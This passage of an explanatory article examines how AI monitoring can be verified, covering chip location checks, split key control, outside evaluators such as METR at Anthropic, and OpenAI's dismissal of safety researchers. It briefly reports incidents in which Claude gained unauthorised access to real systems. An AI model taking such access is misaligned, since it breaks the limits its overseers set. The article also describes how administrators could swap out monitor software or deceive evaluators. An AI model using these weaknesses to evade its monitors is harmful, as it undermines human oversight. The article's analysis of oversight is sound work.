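If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, could not reply in less than 25 milliseconds. The owner can delay a reply to make a chip appear farther away, but cannot make it appear closer without copying its secret key. The check helps a government find an operator, but it doesn't monitor the AI because it doesn't show what the chip is doing.

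American interest in location checks comes mainly from export controls on chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department six months after passage to require such checks on advanced chips for export. Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring the idea. In December, Nvidia confirmed that it had built optional software that can show a chip's location.

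The Chinese government has objected to the prospect of such controls. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and argued against building in secret access or remote off-switches because hackers could exploit them. Buyers who distrust the seller's government may choose another supplier, so a monitoring device that only one side controls could end up on fewer chips.

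### Several keys instead of one

A single administrator can often change a monitor's settings. Under split control, the system accepts a change only if several people, preferably from different organisations, approve it. The mathematics dates from 1979, when the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a secret key into shares so that, for example, any two of three people can reconstruct it but one alone learns nothing about it.

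Suppose an operator, a regulator and a civil-liberties group each hold one key to a monitor, and each independently has a 5% chance of being compromised. The number of signatures required determines which danger is greater.

| Signatures needed | Chance that compromised holders can weaken the monitor | Chance that they can block a necessary repair |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 14% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
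| All three | 0.01% | 14% |

A two-of-three rule is a sensible compromise here. A similar rule could protect users, for instance by requiring both the operator and a court officer to approve opening a flagged chat.

The calculation assumes that the three holders are independent, which is false if one government can give orders to all of them. The software that counts the signatures runs on the operator's machines, so an administrator could replace it with a version that needs no signatures, unless attestation or an inspector would reveal the change.

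Split control is common for encryption keys and software releases. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is a partial example in AI, because the customer holds the text while OpenAI supplies the detector. No leading AI company is publicly known to need an outsider's signature before changing a monitor.

### Outside evaluators

Evaluators can examine things that no device measures, such as whether staff take alerts seriously. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual trade-off between outside auditors, who may lack access to critical data, and internal auditors, who may have conflicts of interest. METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 shows how much difference access makes.

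In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models and gave METR a fuller internal version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July. They attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited abilities, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

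The public report omitted some examples that led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Its readers would therefore have had too favourable a view of the monitoring, which METR's review could correct without disclosing the examples. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments.

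Before that review appeared, Anthropic had agreed to broader access for later ones. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, describes employee-like access for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and a workspace. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to remove sensitive details.

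That power mattered three weeks later, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the assessment's findings depended on them.

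A disagreement over how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research shows what outsiders can miss. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the internal version of the report called it "plausible" that the company had exceeded that factor. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the internal indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

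Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the material was commercially sensitive. Brinsa quotes METR's view that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR had interviewed staff and read internal data from August to October, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. Outsiders now have to trust METR as well as Anthropic, although METR is less likely to repeat Anthropic's mistakes than Anthropic is to overlook them.

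Preparing for outside review has already exposed one such mistake. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling material for METR later came across records that this search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million records and found no others as severe. Its staff might not have looked at the missed records without METR's request.

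Critics doubt that such arrangements can restrain a company. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the industry, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations but does accept free use of the companies' models, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic published the new terms. Giving up the veto answers part of the criticism, but not the point about revocation. AI companies have pledged in a White House accord to work with outside evaluators, but a company could still end a voluntary arrangement just when the evaluators found something serious.

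Even with guaranteed access, auditors would have few standard claims to check, because, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. It is easier to check whether a monitor is switched on, and evaluators on site could do that now. They would still depend on staff to answer honestly about anything they could not examine themselves, so a company determined to deceive them would have a fair chance of succeeding.

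### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees need no permission to enter, and they often know which questions an evaluator should ask. But the operator can dismiss them. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, by 2 October 2026, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026).

OpenAI called it a "breach of trust". In a public statement on 9 October, it said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details of what they had done.

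The researchers dispute this account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak reported being told that the firing was over how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

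Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because the messages and OpenAI's investigation are not public. A company can have good reasons to punish a leak, even one to a trusted evaluator. But rules against leaks can stop an evaluator from learning what managers would prefer to hide, and the company decides what counts as sensitive. The researchers feared that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside monitors, and it announced its pilot of embedded assessments in November.

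Even a modest loss of confidence could matter. In the earlier example, 20 employees each have a 10% chance of reporting misuse, and the misuse stays secret 12% of the time. If fear of dismissal halves each person's chance of reporting, it stays secret 36% of the time.

California's SB 53 prohibits large AI developers from punishing certain safety staff who disclose a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or particular people inside the company. It doesn't cover disclosures to private evaluators such as METR. A researcher with evidence of such a danger might therefore be safer taking it to the attorney general than to the experts best able to interpret it. Lawmakers could fix this by letting staff speak freely to any evaluator that the company has formally admitted.

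### Who lets the inspectors in

| Method | What it can prove | Who needs to be trusted instead | Who must allow it | Maturity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident log | Nobody changed old entries | Outsider who keeps the fingerprints | Operator | Standard for website certificates | Entries that nobody wrote |
| Attestation | Approved software is running on one machine | Chip maker and software reviewers | Operator or host | In commercial use | Physical attacks; other machines |
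| Re-running a sample | Recorded answers came from the declared model | Whoever runs the trusted copy | Operator, unless the weights are open | Experimental | Rare tampering; incomplete traffic |
| Location check | A chip is near a trusted server | Chip maker and server owner | Chip seller or buyer | Early products | No information about use |
| Network device | The log matches the traffic | Device makers and inspectors | Owner of the building | Proposal | Hidden cables |
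| Split control | Enough key holders approved a change | Most of the key holders | Operator | Common for keys, rare for AI monitors | Holders who answer to one government |
| Outside evaluators | How monitoring works in practice | Evaluators | Operator | Voluntary pilots | Access can end |
| Whistleblowers | What insiders know | Employees | Nobody | Some legal protection | Dismissal and secrecy |

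Most of the methods work only if the operator or the building's owner lets someone in. A regulator can partly get around this limit. Testers can send questions to any public service, and the victims of an AI agent can examine their own systems, as Hugging Face did. A chip maker can build in a location check before the chip leaves the factory. But none of these shows whether the operator's own monitor is working.

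Pressure on an operator to admit inspectors works best before the operator gets what it wants. A government can attach conditions to an export licence, and a bank can demand attestation before it signs a contract. If the operator is a government, or acts on a government's orders, only another state with something to offer or withhold is likely to get it to admit inspectors.

A refusal can still be informative. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 operators are compromised, and that 80% of those refuse an inspection, compared with 10% of the 950 sound ones. Then 40 compromised and 95 sound operators refuse, so the chance that a refusing operator is compromised is about 30%, up from 5%. These figures are invented, and they assume that inspection is normal. Where nearly every company turns inspectors away to protect its trade secrets, a regulator learns almost nothing from a refusal.
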